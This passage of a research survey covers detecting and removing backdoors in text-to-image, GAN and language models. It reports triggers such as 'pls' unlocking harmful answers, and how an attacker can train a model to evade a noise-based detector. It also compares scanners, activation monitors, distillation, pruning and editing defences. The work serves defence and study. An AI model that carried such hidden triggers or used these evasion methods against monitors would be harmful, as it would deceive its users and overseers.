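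| Attack | T2IShield, simple | T2IShield, detailed | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 51.6% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 49.6% | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | 51.0% | 49.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 63.7% | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| DreamBooth | 53.1% | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

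T2IShield did little better than guessing on most attacks that it wasn't designed for. VillanDiffusion was the easiest to detect because its triggered images all look alike and the attack changes the model a lot. Attacks that change only one object in the picture, such as EvilEdit, were much harder to detect. The new detector had the best results, but its developers chose the tests, as T2IShield's developers did when it succeeded earlier.

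Accuracy was lower on SDXL, at 78.5% on average and 66.4% for EvilEdit. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, the researchers tested only BadT2I and had to adapt the measurement to the model. Accuracy there was 81.1%.

Even 94% accuracy may not be enough for routine screening. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger and the detector were equally accurate on clean and triggered prompts, it would raise more than 600 false alarms for every trigger it found.

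An attacker who knows about the detector can train the backdoored model to keep neighbouring noise estimates similar. This made detection less accurate, but it also damaged the generated images, with and without the trigger. Users can also change how strongly the image follows the prompt, and the detector did much worse when its clean measurements came from a different setting. Auditors would therefore need separate clean measurements for each setting.

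### Backdoors in language models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In some, the word "pls" made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Others labelled dangerous requests as safe or wrote negatively about a particular person. The defender in these tests has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

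One method used gradients to search for a short string that makes the model comply. It found ordinary jailbreaks, which can work on clean models too, but never the planted trigger. A much simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, in 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

However, the simple method was tested under favorable conditions. The researchers included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate at the position where the model had learned to respond to it. A real defender could try every one-token trigger in the vocabulary, but searching for longer triggers quickly becomes impractical. With 24,000 tokens there are 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each in 150 prompts would take about 86 billion responses. Some of the backdoors also have no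 trigger word, because the model reacts to the subject of the conversation.

Defenders may not need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate backdoors. Hughes and colleagues point out that some poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which is a warning sign even if nobody finds the trigger.

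Another approach exploits language models' tendency to memorise training text. Trigger-in-the-Haystack, a 2026 scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, lets the suspect model generate text freely and searches the output for pieces of poisoned examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that what appears to be the same scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters.

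This method works more easily when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 outputs sampled freely from the model was related to the backdoor, and that output, a question about a Harry Potter title, would not have activated it.

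Several defences rely on a guess about the attack, as the search for a GAN's target does. *BackFlush* (2026) describes SANDE, which assumes a malicious output and looks for an input that produces it. The same paper criticises two other methods. ConfGuard looks for unusually confident predictions, but becomes impractical when the vocabulary is large or one trigger has several effects. POTS looks for unusual changes in the weights between saved versions of a model, but treats poison from early in training as normal.

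A defender can also monitor a model while it is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests on models that researchers had backdoored for the experiment, in which a simple classifier used the model's internal values to detect when a backdoor was about to act. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, the classifier gave the triggered one the higher score more than 99% of the time, and it didn't need training on the trigger to do so. This kind of monitor doesn't identify the trigger, but it could stop a response in time.

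Inspecting a language model's weights for a separate malicious component may not work. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that make models switch language. They identified the ten attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The two lists had three to six heads in common, or 18% to 43% of all heads on either list. The backdoor thus reuses parts that the model needs for ordinary work, unlike ReX, which keeps its additions separate.

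### Removing a backdoor

A company that still has its training data can remove the poisoned samples and retrain. This works only if it finds enough of them. Retraining with a trustworthy program removes logic corruption even if the company never learns what the attacker changed. But retraining is expensive, and someone who downloaded a model usually can't do it.

Further training on clean data takes less computation but is unreliable. It slowly weakened the language backdoors described earlier, but a backdoored GAN still produced recognisable target pictures afterwards. Rawat and colleagues tested distillation, in which a new generator learns to copy the suspect one's outputs for random codes. Random codes almost never include the trigger, so the new generator has no malicious output to copy. The defender doesn't need the original training data for this.

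For each backdoored digit generator, one summed squared error measured how far the triggered output was from the devil's face after distillation, and another measured how much the ordinary digits had changed.

| Attack | Distance from the devil's face | Change in ordinary digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two discriminators | 1,418 | 14.4 |
| TrAIL | 980 | 12.2 |
| ReD | 2,304 | 17.5 |
| ReX | 2,314 | 24.1 |

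Distillation removed the exact target in all four cases, judging by the distances, which had all been below 0.5 beforehand. ReD and ReX were the easiest to remove. Distillation also changed the ordinary digits, typically by 0.12 to 0.18 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. Nobody appears to have tested it on a model as large as StyleGAN, where Rawat and colleagues expect it to take a lot of computation.

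They also pruned each generator by switching off the half of the units in one layer with the lowest average activity. This changed ordinary digits only slightly and spoiled the devil's face in every case except the attack with two discriminators. After pruning, only the ReX generator produced a digit when triggered; the TrAIL and ReD generators produced distorted pictures. Pruning worked better here than it did for Ding and colleagues in image translation, perhaps because a digit generator has more spare capacity.

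For text-to-image models, a defender who knows the trigger can remove its effect by editing the model. *T2IShield* tested this with 16 known triggers. The editing method ReFACT reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 1%. Another method, UCE, reduced it to 20% but left the pictures badly distorted. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, ReFACT again worked almost perfectly on a one-token trigger, but a longer trigger still succeeded 74.5% of the time.

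Wang and colleagues' own method, TNC-Detox, needs one suspicious prompt but not the exact trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt, keeping the original wording so that the trigger stays in, and a clean model makes a picture for each. The defender trains the poisoned model to imitate the clean pictures and move away from its own malicious ones, but only at the generation steps where the detector found a jump. The next table gives averages over four attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

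| Removal method | Attack success afterwards | FID on ordinary prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.9% | 42.9 |
| ReFACT | 48.5% | 43.0 |
| UCE | 23.2% | 90.2 |
| TNC-Detox, training at all steps | 29.7% | 43.5 |
| TNC-Detox, only at suspicious steps | 1.5% | 42.4 |

TNC-Detox took about three minutes on one GPU to repair the model. It worked much better than UCE against EvilEdit, an attack that makes the model draw a zebra when the prompt contains the trigger phrase "beautiful dog". UCE tries to erase the meaning of the trigger phrase, so the zebra disappears but the dog doesn't come back. TNC-Detox uses clean pictures to teach the model what a dog should look like.

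The method requires a second model that responds normally to the suspicious prompt. It also starts from a prompt that the detector has already flagged, so defenders can't rely on it to remove other backdoors. They might have to repeat the process many times for a model with hundreds of backdoors, like those in *Awakening the Hydra*.

For language models, SANDE follows its search with training that suppresses the malicious response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal values in harmful directions while training it to behave well, which improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

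Switching off the right internal features can also suppress the effects of poisoning, but finding them is harder than detecting the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke down the internal values of language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters into simpler features. Some of these features distinguished prompts with a language-switching trigger almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of those made the model change language without any trigger.
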